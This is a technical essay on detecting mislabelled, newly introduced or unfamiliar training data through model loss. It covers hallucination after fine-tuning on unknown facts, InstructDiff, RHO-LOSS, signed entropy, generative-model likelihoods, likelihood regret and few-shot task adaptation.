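Language models are slow to fit correct facts that their earlier training didn't supply. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" (the answer is Hubbard County). Before training, they asked the model each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they recorded a greedy answer, produced by taking the most probable token at every step, and 16 randomly sampled answers. They classed the 36 per cent of facts for which every answer was wrong as unknown, and the 24 per cent for which the greedy answer was always right as highly known.

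Accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs. By then the model answered most of the known training questions correctly but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues tracked accuracy, not loss, but a wrong answer to one of these training questions means that at least one token of the correct answer has a probability of at most one half, and therefore a loss of at least 0.69 nats. An alarm at this point would probably flag many of the unknown facts. Rare facts are the most likely to be flagged, since models store frequent facts strongly and rare ones weakly (*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, 2026).

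Such a flag is a false alarm about the data, but it may still be worth acting on. Removing the unknown facts made almost no difference when training stopped at peak accuracy, but it improved accuracy after 50 epochs, when the model had fitted all its training data. For a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5 per cent at the peak to 25.8 per cent after 50 epochs, and from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent on questions about highly known facts. For a model trained only on highly known facts, accuracy barely changed, from 40.5 to 40.0 per cent. Across all the mixtures of known and unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each 10 per cent of the dataset made up of unknown facts the model had fitted.

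Later experiments had similar results. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model learned the known facts almost perfectly within one or two epochs and reached 93 per cent on held-out questions. As it learned new facts, that figure fell by about 15 points, while a control run without new facts stayed stable. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that even a small amount of new knowledge markedly increased false answers when every fact of one type was new. *The Future of Facts* (2026), summarising the wider literature, also reports that models acquire new facts slowly in fine-tuning and that the process can induce false answers.

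These results favour dropping new facts if the aim is to make better use of what the model already holds. They provide little evidence about what to do when a user wants to teach the model those facts, because the test questions concerned other facts. A strict threshold can also remove too much, since the easiest examples are not always the most useful. Gekhman and colleagues trained one model only on facts for which the most-probable-token answer was right with some sets of worked examples and wrong with others. It reached 43.6 per cent at its peak, against 40.5 for the model trained on highly known facts. On test questions of the same uncertain kind, the scores were 69.9 and 60.1 per cent respectively.

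### A correct answer in an unexpected form

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *InstructDiff*, give an example of a filter that rejects a plainly correct answer. Their method selects data for fine-tuning a language model. It first fine-tunes the model on a random tenth of the data, then compares the loss per token on every example before and after:

ΔNLL = loss under the fine-tuned model − loss under the original model

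The method discards the 10% of examples with the highest values and the 10% with the lowest. It then selects the remaining examples that have the lowest differential entropy, which is the entropy of the original model's predictions minus that of the fine-tuned model's.

One discarded example asks for an antonym of "early" and gives the answer "Late." Su and colleagues report a ΔNLL of 4.14 nats and a rise of 201 in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The loss therefore rose from about 1.2 to 5.3 nats, which means the typical probability of a token in the answer fell from about 31 to 0.5 per cent. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the answer is correct but reject the example because such a large gap suggests unstable gradients.

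They don't explain why the loss rose, but the most likely cause is the form of the answer. If most of the training answers are full sentences, fine-tuning makes an answer like "An antonym of early is late" more probable and a bare word improbable. An update towards the majority raises the loss on any example that differs from it, whether in style or because of an error, as with the mislabelled cat among 99 correctly labelled ones.

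Short correct answers are especially likely to be flagged because the score is an average over tokens. An unexpected opening with a loss of 8 nats adds 4 nats to the average of a two-token answer but only 0.08 to that of a hundred-token answer. Filtering by average loss may therefore remove terse answers and make the trained model wordier than its user wanted.

Su and colleagues also show an example at the opposite extreme, where fine-tuning lowered the loss by 2.84 nats. It asks for the longest palindrome in a sentence and gives the answer "a palindrome", which doesn't read the same backwards. An alarm triggered only by a rising loss would have rejected the correct antonym example and kept this one.

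Without the filter, the final models scored 2.6 points lower in mathematics, 1.7 in following general instructions, 5.6 in medicine and 4.9 in programming. But Su and colleagues removed both cuts together in this test, so it doesn't show how much the upper cut contributes or whether correct examples such as "Late." would have done any harm.

### Discarding high-loss examples or repeating them

Co-teaching and similar methods train on the examples with the lowest loss and leave out the rest. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, does almost the opposite. It trains a first model, collects the training examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a second model with more weight on those examples. The method aims to improve accuracy on minority groups. For instance, if most cats in a dataset are indoors, a network may rely on furniture to recognize cats and misclassify the few in gardens.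 Giving those few more weight raises the training loss of a network that relies on furniture.

Leaving out high-loss examples makes sense if most of them have wrong labels, or if the correct ones resemble others that remain. Giving them more weight makes sense if nearly all labels are right and the high losses come from groups that the majority's pattern doesn't fit. The running example, with its 100 night photographs, meets neither condition. The table shows the effect of each treatment of the 670 flagged photographs, as a percentage of the total training weight.

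| Treatment of flagged photographs | Wrong labels | Night photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Discard | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Count five times | 7.3 | 3.3 |

Discarding high-loss examples removes most of the night photographs along with the wrong labels, and giving high-loss examples extra weight more than triples the influence of both groups. Because the loss is high in both, it can't be used alone to decide which treatment is better. The user needs outside knowledge, such as a small sample of flagged examples with checked labels.

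Comparisons by Su and colleagues suggest that the answer varies by subject. They fine-tuned models on the tenth of the data with the lowest perplexity under the original model, the tenth with the highest, or a random tenth. Ranking by perplexity gives the same order as ranking by loss per token. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Training data | Mathematics | General instructions | Medicine |
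|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | 27.04 | 5.66 | 49.81 |
| Highest loss | 22.83 | 5.63 | 50.50 |
| Random | 25.80 | 3.81 | 46.76 |

In mathematics, the high-loss examples were worse than random ones. In the other two subjects, they were better than random ones and about as good as the low-loss examples. These losses were measured before fine-tuning, so the results don't test an alarm based on which examples the model fits during training. They are evidence against rejecting an example because its initial loss is high.

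### Subtracting a reference model's loss

A reference model can help to separate examples that nobody could predict from those that the current model hasn't learned yet. RHO-LOSS, a method from 2022, trains the reference model on held-out data and scores each example by

score = loss under the current model − loss under the reference model

Training then concentrates on the examples with the highest scores. Rho-1, a later method for language models, applies the same subtraction to single tokens. With invented losses in nats, the score works like this:

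| Photograph | Current model | Reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox at night, with similar photographs in the reference data | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Fox at night, with none in the reference data | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Animal too blurred to identify | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Cat labelled "truck" | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |

A high score is good evidence that an example is learnable, as with the fox in the top row, which an alarm based on loss alone would wrongly flag. A score near zero is much harder to interpret, because a wrong label, an ambiguous picture and a rare correct example can all produce it.

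A reference model can distinguish only some rare examples from corrupted ones, because its own data may lack some rare groups. A group that makes up one in 10,000 photographs has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a reference set of 10,000, and a 90 per cent chance of being absent from a set of 1,000. A reference model can also inherit errors. If its data contains the same systematic mistake as the training data, its loss on that mistake is low, so the mistake is scored as worth learning.

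InstructDiff's ΔNLL is also a difference between two models' losses, but there a high value counts against an example, because it means that training on other examples made this one less probable. The method's results depend heavily on the models used. Using 100 examples instead of 1,000 in the first round of fine-tuning lowered the average mathematics score from 31.63 to 25.03. Su and colleagues also had different models select data from the same pool. Two sizes of Qwen2.5 agreed on more than 60 per cent of their selections, but Qwen and Llama models shared only 15 to 20 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent expected if each had picked a tenth of the pool at random. Because an answer's correctness doesn't depend on the model, such low agreement suggests that the selection depends more on how well an example suits a given model than on whether it is correct.

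### Following an example through training

Another way to separate wrong labels from rare examples is to see which ones a model forgets. Maini and colleagues proposed in 2022 to train a model on one part of a dataset, continue on another part, and record when it stops predicting the labels from the first. The simplified model of training explains why this could work. An update that raises the "cat" output for a new photograph of a cat raises it almost as much for an old, mislabelled photograph that looks very similar, so the network soon returns to the correct class. The output for a rare photograph with a similarity of zero to the new data doesn't change, so the network keeps predicting its label. But the network would also keep predicting a wrong label on a rare photograph, so the test can't find errors among rare examples, where they are hardest to recognise.

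Li and colleagues use the whole course of training instead. They found that the entropy of the predictions can follow nearly the same curve for a mislabelled image and for a hard example. The two differed in how often the network's top class matched the label. Hard examples alternated between matching and not matching, while most mislabelled ones failed to match throughout. The method therefore gives the entropy H a sign:

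signed entropy = +H if the top class matches the label, −H if it does not

One method adds up each example's values from all epochs and treats low totals as suspect. A hard example typically starts with negative values and later gains positive ones, so its total ends up near the middle.

Li and colleagues set the cut-off by moving a random sample of the images into an invented extra class, such as "other lesions", and taking the average total of that sample. They tested the method on 10,015 skin images, with wrong labels based on the classes that a trained classifier typically confuses. The table gives F1 in per cent.

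| Score | 10% wrong labels | 50% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy without the sign | 35.3 | 63.7 |
| AUM (mean margin) | 43.0 | 71.4 |
| Signed entropy | 47.8 | 79.9 |

The sign clearly helps, but base rates still matter most when errors are few. If the method caught 90 per cent of the wrong labels, an F1 of 47.8 per cent means that only about a third of the labels it flagged were wrong. On real human errors in CIFAR-100, its F1 was 81.4 per cent, compared with 74.5 for AUM.

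The score is close to zero whenever the network is confident, whether or not its prediction matches the label. If the network gives a cat labelled "truck" a probability of 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "truck", the signed entropy is −0.06, close to the +0.06 of an equally confident match. Confident disagreements with the label therefore add almost nothing to the total, which depends mainly on epochs when the network is still uncertain. Results on prostate tissue with half the labels wrong fit this account. Using only the first 50 of the 150 epochs gave an F1 of 75.3 per cent, against 81.9 for the full run. Every 50-epoch window that began later gave between 49.9 and 56.8. Flagging a random half of the examples would give 50.

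In the same tissue experiment, the method wrongly flagged between 13.7 and 25.9 per cent of the correct labels, depending on the class. The smallest class had the lowest rate, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the method doesn't remove minority patterns disproportionately. But that class had 4,102 images, against nearly 7,000 in the others, so it wasn't rare in Feldman's sense. The experiment also didn't measure false alarms for small groups within a class.

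### A threshold for each subject

Some false alarms come from comparing losses across subjects when some subjects are less predictable than others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted the documents in CCI4.0, a Chinese and English dataset for training language models, into 26 subjects and computed the loss on each document. Losses were highest for games and among the lowest for law and government, where the language is more formal and the terms are more settled. A single threshold would therefore remove many sound texts about games and keep garbled legal ones. The researchers instead removed the 0.5 per cent of documents with the highest loss within each subject. They chose this small share because a lower loss threshold would also have removed informative examples.

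They expect this to remove most of the probable errors and severe anomalies, but it can only do so if such documents are very rare. If 2 per cent of the documents were bad, a filter that removes 0.5 per cent would catch at most a quarter of them. They don't report a separate test of the filter. A model trained on the finished dataset averaged 33.09 on a set of benchmarks, against 32.92 for one trained on a high-quality selection from the dataset's main English source. That comparison covers the whole pipeline, including several quality classifiers and the removal of duplicates.

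Equal quotas can also miss bad data when it is spread unevenly across labels. In the running example, dividing the 670 flags equally among the ten labels would allow 67 per label. If all 200 mislabeled photographs were labeled "truck", the alarm could find at most 67 of them, and the other 603 flags would fall on correctly labeled photographs.

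## Unfamiliar inputs that get a low loss

A loss alarm misses a foreign input that has a low loss from the start. Such misses count against premise 3, that foreign data is hard to fit. The clearest cases come from generative models, which learn to predict the input itself and need no label. A generative model of images gives every possible image x a likelihood p(x), and its loss is −log p(x). A language model does the same for text.

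Researchers usually divide this loss by the number of values in the image and report it in bits per dimension, where one bit is 0.69 nats. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A model that gives all 256 possibilities equal probability has a loss of 8 bits per dimension.

### House numbers and animals

An old proposal for detecting unfamiliar inputs is to train a generative model on familiar data and reject inputs to which it assigns low probability. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) tested this with Glow, which converts an image into random-looking numbers through reversible steps and can therefore compute the image's likelihood exactly. The researchers trained Glow on one set of images and measured its loss on another, in bits per dimension.

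| Training images | Loss on new images of the same kind | Foreign images | Loss on foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.39 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.83 |

Glow's loss was on average about 3,300 bits per image lower on house numbers, which it had not trained on, than on new photographs of the kind it had trained on. The whole distribution of losses was lower, so a few odd images did not cause the difference. House numbers also had a lower loss than familiar images when Glow had trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet. The same happened with two other types of model, including PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts tokens.

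The effect does not occur when the two datasets are swapped. A Glow model trained on house numbers had a loss of 2.06 on new house numbers and a higher loss on CIFAR-10.

The loss on house numbers was below the loss on CIFAR-10 throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have made the loss on CIFAR-10 the lower of the two. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models barely changed the result.

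### Simple images are cheap to predict

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the low loss on the house numbers to their pixel values, which have roughly the same average as those in the training data but vary less. The house numbers therefore lie inside the range that the model learned in training.

A bell curve over a single number shows how this lowers the loss. If the model is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v, its average loss on data with mean 0 and variance s is

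½ ln(2πv) + s/(2v)

With v = 1, the loss is 1.42 nats on data like the training data (s = 1) but 1.04 nats on narrower data with s = 0.25. If we train on the narrow data instead, so that v = 0.25, the loss is 0.73 nats on the narrow data and 2.23 nats on the broad data (s = 1). The narrow data has the lower loss under both models, which matches the one-way effect in the images.

For real images, Nalisnick and colleagues approximate the log-likelihood near the average image by a quadratic. For a simplified version of Glow, this approximation predicts a lower loss on house numbers whatever the parameter values. It is crude and doesn't cover the full model, but it also predicts that moving all pixel values towards mid-grey will lower the loss. They tested this on both datasets, and the loss fell on both.

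Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, give a related explanation based on how much detail an image contains. Of the datasets they tested on a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, single-colour images had the lowest loss and random noise had the highest. When they averaged noise images over increasingly large blocks of pixels, the loss fell at every step. But averaging reduces both the variation in pixel values and the detail, so this experiment can't separate their effects on the loss.

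Stronger evidence comes from a comparison with ordinary file compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed size was stronger than −0.9. Ranking images by compressed size would therefore detect unfamiliar images about as well as ranking them by the model's loss. Repetitive text has a low loss for a similar reason.

Serrà and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the compressed size L(x), also in bits per dimension:

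S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Here p(x) stands for the likelihood per dimension. The compressor acts as a reference model of images in general, with no information about the training data. As an invented example, suppose a plain foreign image has a loss of 1.0 and a compressed size of 0.3, while a familiar photograph has a loss of 3.4 and a compressed size of 5.0. Subtracting size from loss gives 0.7 for the foreign image and −1.6 for the familiar one, so the foreign image correctly gets the more suspicious score.

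With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised AUROC for house numbers from 8.3 to 95.0 per cent, where 50 is chance. It helped less when the unfamiliar images were about as detailed as the training images. For CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes, AUROC rose from 58.2 to 73.6 per cent with Glow, but only from 52.6 to 53.5 per cent with a version of PixelCNN.

### The most probable image is not a typical one

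A low loss can be a sign that an input is unfamiliar. In a bell curve over 3,072 independent values, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable point has every value at 0, but random draws almost never come near it. They lie about √3,072, or 55, from the centre, because small deviations in thousands of values add up. Their losses fall in a narrow band, with a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, and the points with losses in this band are known as the typical set. The loss at the centre is 1,536 nats below the average loss of a random draw, so the centre is far outside the typical set.

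Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turn this into a test with two thresholds. For a batch of M images, they compute

|average loss of the batch − average training loss|

and flag the batch if the difference is larger than almost all the differences they find in random batches of familiar held-out images. An unusually low loss is then as suspicious as an unusually high one.

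For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 per cent of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1 per cent of familiar batches. It needs a batch because the losses of single familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. It also fails when unfamiliar images have the same average loss as familiar ones. With PixelCNN trained on images of clothing, it flagged only 1 per cent of batches of 25 images of printed letters.

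Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, consider the cause unresolved, noting that other researchers have since disputed the typicality explanation and blame errors in the models' likelihood estimates. The two-sided test works whenever the average losses differ, whatever the cause.

### Autoencoders that reproduce anomalies

Detectors that flag poorly reproduced inputs as abnormal often use an autoencoder, which compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) reports failures of this approach on tabular data and real images from common benchmarks, and argues that these failures are not rare edge cases.

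*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), citing Bouman and Heskes (2025), describes how an autoencoder can rebuild anomalies accurately by interpolating between groups of normal data or by extrapolating beyond them. Suppose all the training points lie on the line y = 2x, half of them near x = 0 and half near x = 1. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code learns the line and rebuilds every point on it exactly, including anomalies such as (0.5, 1), between the groups, and (100, 200), far outside them. A normal point with a little measurement noise, such as (1, 2.1), has a larger reconstruction error than either anomaly.

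The detector therefore finds only deviations from the pattern that the code can express. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* concludes that researchers still have a poor understanding of when such detectors are reliable.

### Likelihood regret

*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) measures how much the loss on a single image improves when part of the model adapts to that image. The model is a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder that also estimates likelihoods. Its encoder turns an image x into a bell curve q(z|x) over possible codes z, described by a mean and a variance. Its decoder turns a code into probabilities p(x|z) for the pixel values. A fixed bell curve p(z), called the prior, describes how common each code should be.

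The exact likelihood of an image is an average over all possible codes, which is too expensive to compute. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, the ELBO (evidence lower bound):

ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

In the first term, E_q is the average over codes drawn from the encoder's curve. This term is large when the decoder rebuilds the image well. The second term, the KL divergence, is a penalty that grows as the encoder's curve moves away from the prior.

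Likelihood regret is the gain in this bound when the encoder's curve is the best possible one for the image:

LR(x) = ELBO(x) with the best curve for x − ELBO(x) with the trained encoder's curve

The decoder is the same in both terms. For each test image, the program takes these steps:

1. Estimate the image's log-likelihood with the trained VAE.
2. Starting from the trained encoder, take 100 optimisation steps that raise the ELBO on this image alone, and leave the decoder unchanged.
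3. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the refitted encoder.
4. Subtract the estimate in step 1 from the one in step 3. A large difference marks the image as foreign.

Refitting the encoder doesn't change the image's true likelihood under the model, which depends only on the decoder and the prior. It improves the estimate of that likelihood. The true log-likelihood exceeds the ELBO by the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes and the ideal distribution for that image, and refitting narrows this gap. Likelihood regret therefore measures how poorly the trained encoder codes the image. An image of a house number may be easy to predict and still have high regret, because the encoder wasn't trained on house numbers.

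Xiao and colleagues compared 5,000 familiar images with 5,000 foreign ones for each pair of datasets. The table gives AUROC as a percentage. The complexity score of Serrà and colleagues is computed from PNG files.

| Training images | Foreign images | Plain likelihood | Complexity score | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 20.1 | 94.6 | 98.8 |
| FashionMNIST | Japanese characters | 73.1 | 70.8 | 99.4 |
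| FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.8 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 19.3 | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 46.5 | 64.1 | 71.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 49.4 | 62.4 | 69.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single colours | 25.8 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 100.0 | 3.2 | 99.4 |

Likelihood regret is the only score in the table that is well above chance in every row. It is still weak on faces and scenes, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to textures similar to those in CIFAR-10. At a true-positive rate of 80 per cent, the false-positive rate was 37 per cent for faces and 46 per cent for scenes.

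The results on noise deserve less weight. Xiao and colleagues report an average loss of 5.98 bits per dimension on noise for the VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The noise floor is 8 bits per dimension when each colour value is drawn independently from 256 equally likely values, so either the noise was less random than that or the loss estimate is wrong. An estimate that is too low would also help explain why the complexity score failed on noise.

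The computation took less than 0.3 seconds per image on average, about as long as estimating the likelihood. At that speed, screening the 10,000 photographs in the running example would take up to 50 minutes, whereas an ordinary loss alarm adds almost no time.

### When a large improvement is a warning

Likelihood regret reverses the usual reading of adaptation. A loss alarm flags an example whose loss stays high, while likelihood regret flags one whose loss falls a long way. With invented losses in bits per dimension, an alarm threshold of 4 and a regret threshold of 0.3, the two disagree on half of these images:

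| Image | Loss before | Loss after | Improvement | Loss alarm | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photograph | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | Pass | Pass |
| Plain foreign image | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 | Pass | Flag |
| Detailed foreign image | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | Flag | Flag |
| Image the decoder cannot produce | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 | Flag | Pass |

A large improvement from refitting is a warning only if the model already fits familiar data about as well as it can, so that refitting helps little on familiar images. This is less true when a model overfits, because refitting then also improves the fit to new images of the familiar kind. Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why AUROC on house numbers fell from 87.5 to 79.0 per cent when they used a VAE with four times as many channels.

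When a model is fine-tuned on a new task with a new output layer, by contrast, even sound examples start with a high loss and should improve a lot. An example is then suspicious if it fails to improve while similar ones do. The loss on the infrared cat from the introduction starts high and falls quickly, so the picture is foreign to the original model but still learnable. Someone who wants to keep the model within its original domain might reject the picture, while someone who wants to extend that domain should keep it.

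The size of the improvement also depends on which parameters can change. When Xiao and colleagues refitted the decoder along with the encoder, AUROC on digits for the model trained on clothing fell from 98.8 to 12.4 per cent. On noise it was 0.1 per cent, which means that noise images almost always improved less than familiar ones. An unusually small improvement would therefore have identified noise almost perfectly in that experiment, but it would have missed images of a single colour, which almost always improved more than familiar ones (AUROC 98.9 per cent).

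Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, because a decoder that is also refitted can adapt to any single image, familiar or not. Keeping the decoder fixed prevents this, since refitting the encoder can only select among images the decoder can already produce. Ordinary fine-tuning updates many more parameters, so its improvement on a single example probably can't serve as likelihood regret without a similar restriction. Adapting to a set of examples is a different test, because the examples can constrain one another.

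### No guarantee of beating plain likelihood

Li and colleagues object that likelihood regret can do worse than the plain likelihood it is meant to improve on. They judge a score by the gap between its average on familiar images and its average on foreign ones, with signs chosen so that familiar images should score higher. For plain likelihood, the gap is

G(before) = average log p(familiar) − average log p(foreign)

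using the trained encoder. Let G(after) be the same gap with an encoder refitted to each image. With its sign reversed, likelihood regret is the log-likelihood before refitting minus the log-likelihood after it, so its gap is G(before) − G(after). Its advantage over plain likelihood is therefore

(G(before) − G(after)) − G(before) = −G(after)

The advantage is positive only if foreign images still have the higher likelihood after refitting. This is probably true when plain likelihood fails, as it does on images of house numbers for a model trained on CIFAR-10. When plain likelihood already works, the subtraction can remove a useful signal.

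A negative advantage doesn't prove that detection gets worse, because the gap, unlike AUROC, depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every log-likelihood would halve the gap but leave the order of the images, and so the AUROC, unchanged.

The experiments support the objection more directly. These are some of the AUROC scores, in per cent, that Li and colleagues obtained with their own VAEs.

| Training images | Foreign images | Plain likelihood | Likelihood regret | Resultant |
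|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 24.9 | 85.5 | 94.5 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 23.5 | 96.7 | 99.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 7.7 | 34.9 | 88.3 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 94.8 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces | 58.2 | 52.8 | 74.8 |

Likelihood regret did worse than plain likelihood in the last two rows, and in the third row it was still worse than chance. Xiao and colleagues had also found a case where it did worse than plain likelihood. With a VAE trained on house numbers and tested against CIFAR-10, likelihood regret reached 92.4 per cent and plain likelihood 98.2. The complexity score has the same problem with these training and test sets. Xiao and colleagues measured it at 51.8 per cent with Glow, barely better than chance.

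Li and colleagues propose a score called Resultant, which modifies the likelihood. It replaces the VAE's fixed prior with a distribution fitted to the codes of the training images, and adds a complexity term that also penalises images more complex than the training data. Resultant matched or beat plain likelihood in all ten pairs of their main comparison. Their proof that it must do so relies on the same gap in averages and on approximations about the data, so the experiments are better evidence here too.

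A user choosing between these scores has to guess what the foreign inputs will look like. Plain likelihood is the better choice if they are more complex than the training data, and likelihood regret is better if they are simpler.

### Language models before and after fine-tuning

A pretrained language model offers a better reference than a file compressor. Zhang (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compares a text's likelihood under a fine-tuned model with its likelihood under the original one. In terms of loss, the comparison is

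score = loss under the original model − loss under the fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning should lower the loss on new text like the fine-tuning data and do little for other text, so a low score marks a text as foreign. The subtraction also cancels much of what makes a text easy or hard for any model. With invented losses in nats per token for a model fine-tuned on legal questions:

| Text | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Score |
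|---|---|---|---|
| New legal question | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Recipe | 1.9 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| One word repeated | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The legal question has the highest loss under the fine-tuned model, so a plain threshold would reject it first. The score correctly puts it ahead of the other two.

Zhang reports that the ratio was effective in tests on texts close to and far from the fine-tuning data, on spam, and on questions outside a question-answering system's subject. The method is also easy to use because it needs no further training, and many original models and their fine-tuned versions are publicly available.

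In Zhang's method, a large improvement marks a text as familiar, because the model adapted to other texts from the familiar domain and the score measures how far that learning carries over to a new text. Likelihood regret adapts the encoder to the image being tested, so a large improvement marks the image as foreign. Zhang's ratio could therefore mislead if the suspect text was in the fine-tuning data, because the model may have lowered its loss on that text by memorising it.

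The ratio uses the same two losses as ΔNLL in InstructDiff, with the opposite sign, and produces the same false alarms. For example, the correct answer "Late." would score −4.14, which would make it look strongly foreign.

Detection may not need a loss. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) measures how far a text's internal representation in a pretrained language model lies from those of familiar texts. This method detected texts from other domains almost perfectly, and it worked better with pretrained models than with fine-tuned ones. Both this result and Zhang's predate current language models, so neither shows how well the methods work on them.

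## Judging a whole task by how well the model adapts to it

An unfamiliar task can consist entirely of familiar inputs, like the photographs in the introduction whose labels named the photographer. An alarm for unfamiliar tasks therefore has to judge a set of examples together, and a natural approach is to flag the set if the model adapts to it poorly. This works only if premise 3, that foreign data is hard to fit, holds for tasks as well as inputs.

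*Multimodal Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning via Task-Aware Modulation* (2019) defines a task by the distribution of its inputs, P(X), and how its labels depend on them, P(Y|X). Researchers usually split a task's data into a support set, on which the model adapts, and a query set, which they hold out to test the adapted model. The support loss is therefore a training loss, and the query loss is a held-out loss.

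### A task with shuffled labels

A task might have a support set of 25 photographs, five each of cats, dogs, foxes, trucks and boats, and a query set with more photographs of the same five classes. In one version of the task every label is correct, while in the other someone has shuffled the labels within each set, so that each label occurs as often as before but is unrelated to the picture.

A flexible network can bring the training loss close to zero on both versions. There are about 623 trillion ways to assign five labels to 25 photographs if each label is used five times, so a random arrangement takes about 49 bits to specify, which even a tiny adapter can store.

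The held-out loss distinguishes the two versions. On the shuffled task, each of the five labels is equally likely whatever a query photograph shows, so the noise floor is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. A network reaches this floor only by giving every label a probability of 0.2, but a network that has memorised the support set is usually more confident. If it gives one label a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.025 each, its expected held-out loss is 2.97 nats. The held-out loss on a shuffled task can therefore rise well above the noise floor while the training loss falls to zero.

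No method can be expected to get a loss below 1.61 nats, but one may do so by luck on a small query set. With 25 query photographs, random guessing gets five right on average and ten or more about 2 per cent of the time. Getting 15 right, or 60 per cent, would be strong evidence that the labels follow a learnable rule.

Partial corruption is harder to recognise. If someone replaces 40 per cent of the labels with random ones, each photograph's label has a 68 per cent chance of being correct, and the noise floor is 1.07 nats. A model might have a held-out loss of 1.07 nats on a correctly labelled but difficult task, so the loss alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two.

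Some rearrangements of the labels do no damage. Of the 623 trillion, 120 keep the five groups of photographs intact. One of these is the correct labelling, and the other 119 only rename the classes, such as by calling every cat "truck" and every truck "cat". If the query set uses the same names, a model with a new output layer can learn the renamed task as easily as the original. A language model would probably start with a high loss on the renamed task, because pretraining has made "cat" the more probable answer for a cat. But once the model has learned the new names, its loss can fall on held-out examples too.

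### When the training loss is enough

The training loss is an adequate test of a task if the model has had no chance to memorise the examples, as in the first pass through the data. The program computes the loss on each batch before updating the model on it, so unless the data contains duplicates, the training loss in that pass is also a held-out loss. On a large task with shuffled labels from five equally common classes, the average loss in that pass would stay at or above about 1.61 nats.

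From the second pass over the data on, a falling training loss may reflect memorisation, so the user needs a query set unless the trainable part of the model is too small to store the labels. Training on 25 photographs usually takes many passes, so the training loss is weak evidence of whether their labels follow a rule.

If there are too few examples to set any aside permanently, the user can cross-validate, each time adapting the model on 20 photographs and testing it on the other five. Each test set should contain one photograph with each label. Leaving out a single photograph instead would make its label rarer than the others in the remaining 24. A model that had learned only the label frequencies would then give that label a probability of 4/24, a loss of 1.79 nats, and so look worse than chance.

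### A starting point for fast adaptation

Five photographs per class are too few to train most networks from scratch. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine proposed in 2017, uses many training tasks to find initial parameters from which a few gradient steps are enough. Jiang, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Meta Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe the method as two nested loops. The inner loop adapts the shared initial parameters θ to task i:

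θ_i = θ − α × (gradient of the support loss on task i at θ)

The outer loop then improves the initial parameters:

θ ← θ − η × (gradient, with respect to θ, of the summed query losses at the adapted parameters θ_i)

Here α and η are learning rates. The outer loop differentiates through the inner one, so it changes θ to lower the held-out loss after adaptation, though the loss before adaptation may stay high.

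The result suits tasks like those in training. *Repurposing Pretrained Models for Robust Out-of-domain Few-Shot Learning* (2021) points out that the step sizes may be wrong for a task unlike those. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, the loss on a task is (h/2)(θ − a)², and adaptation is one gradient step from θ = 0 with step size 1. If every training task has h = 1, this step brings the loss to zero. On a task with h = 3 and a = 1, the same step size overshoots to θ = 3, and the loss rises from 1.5 to 6. A step size of one third would have solved that task in one step, so a high loss after adaptation doesn't show that a task is hard to learn.

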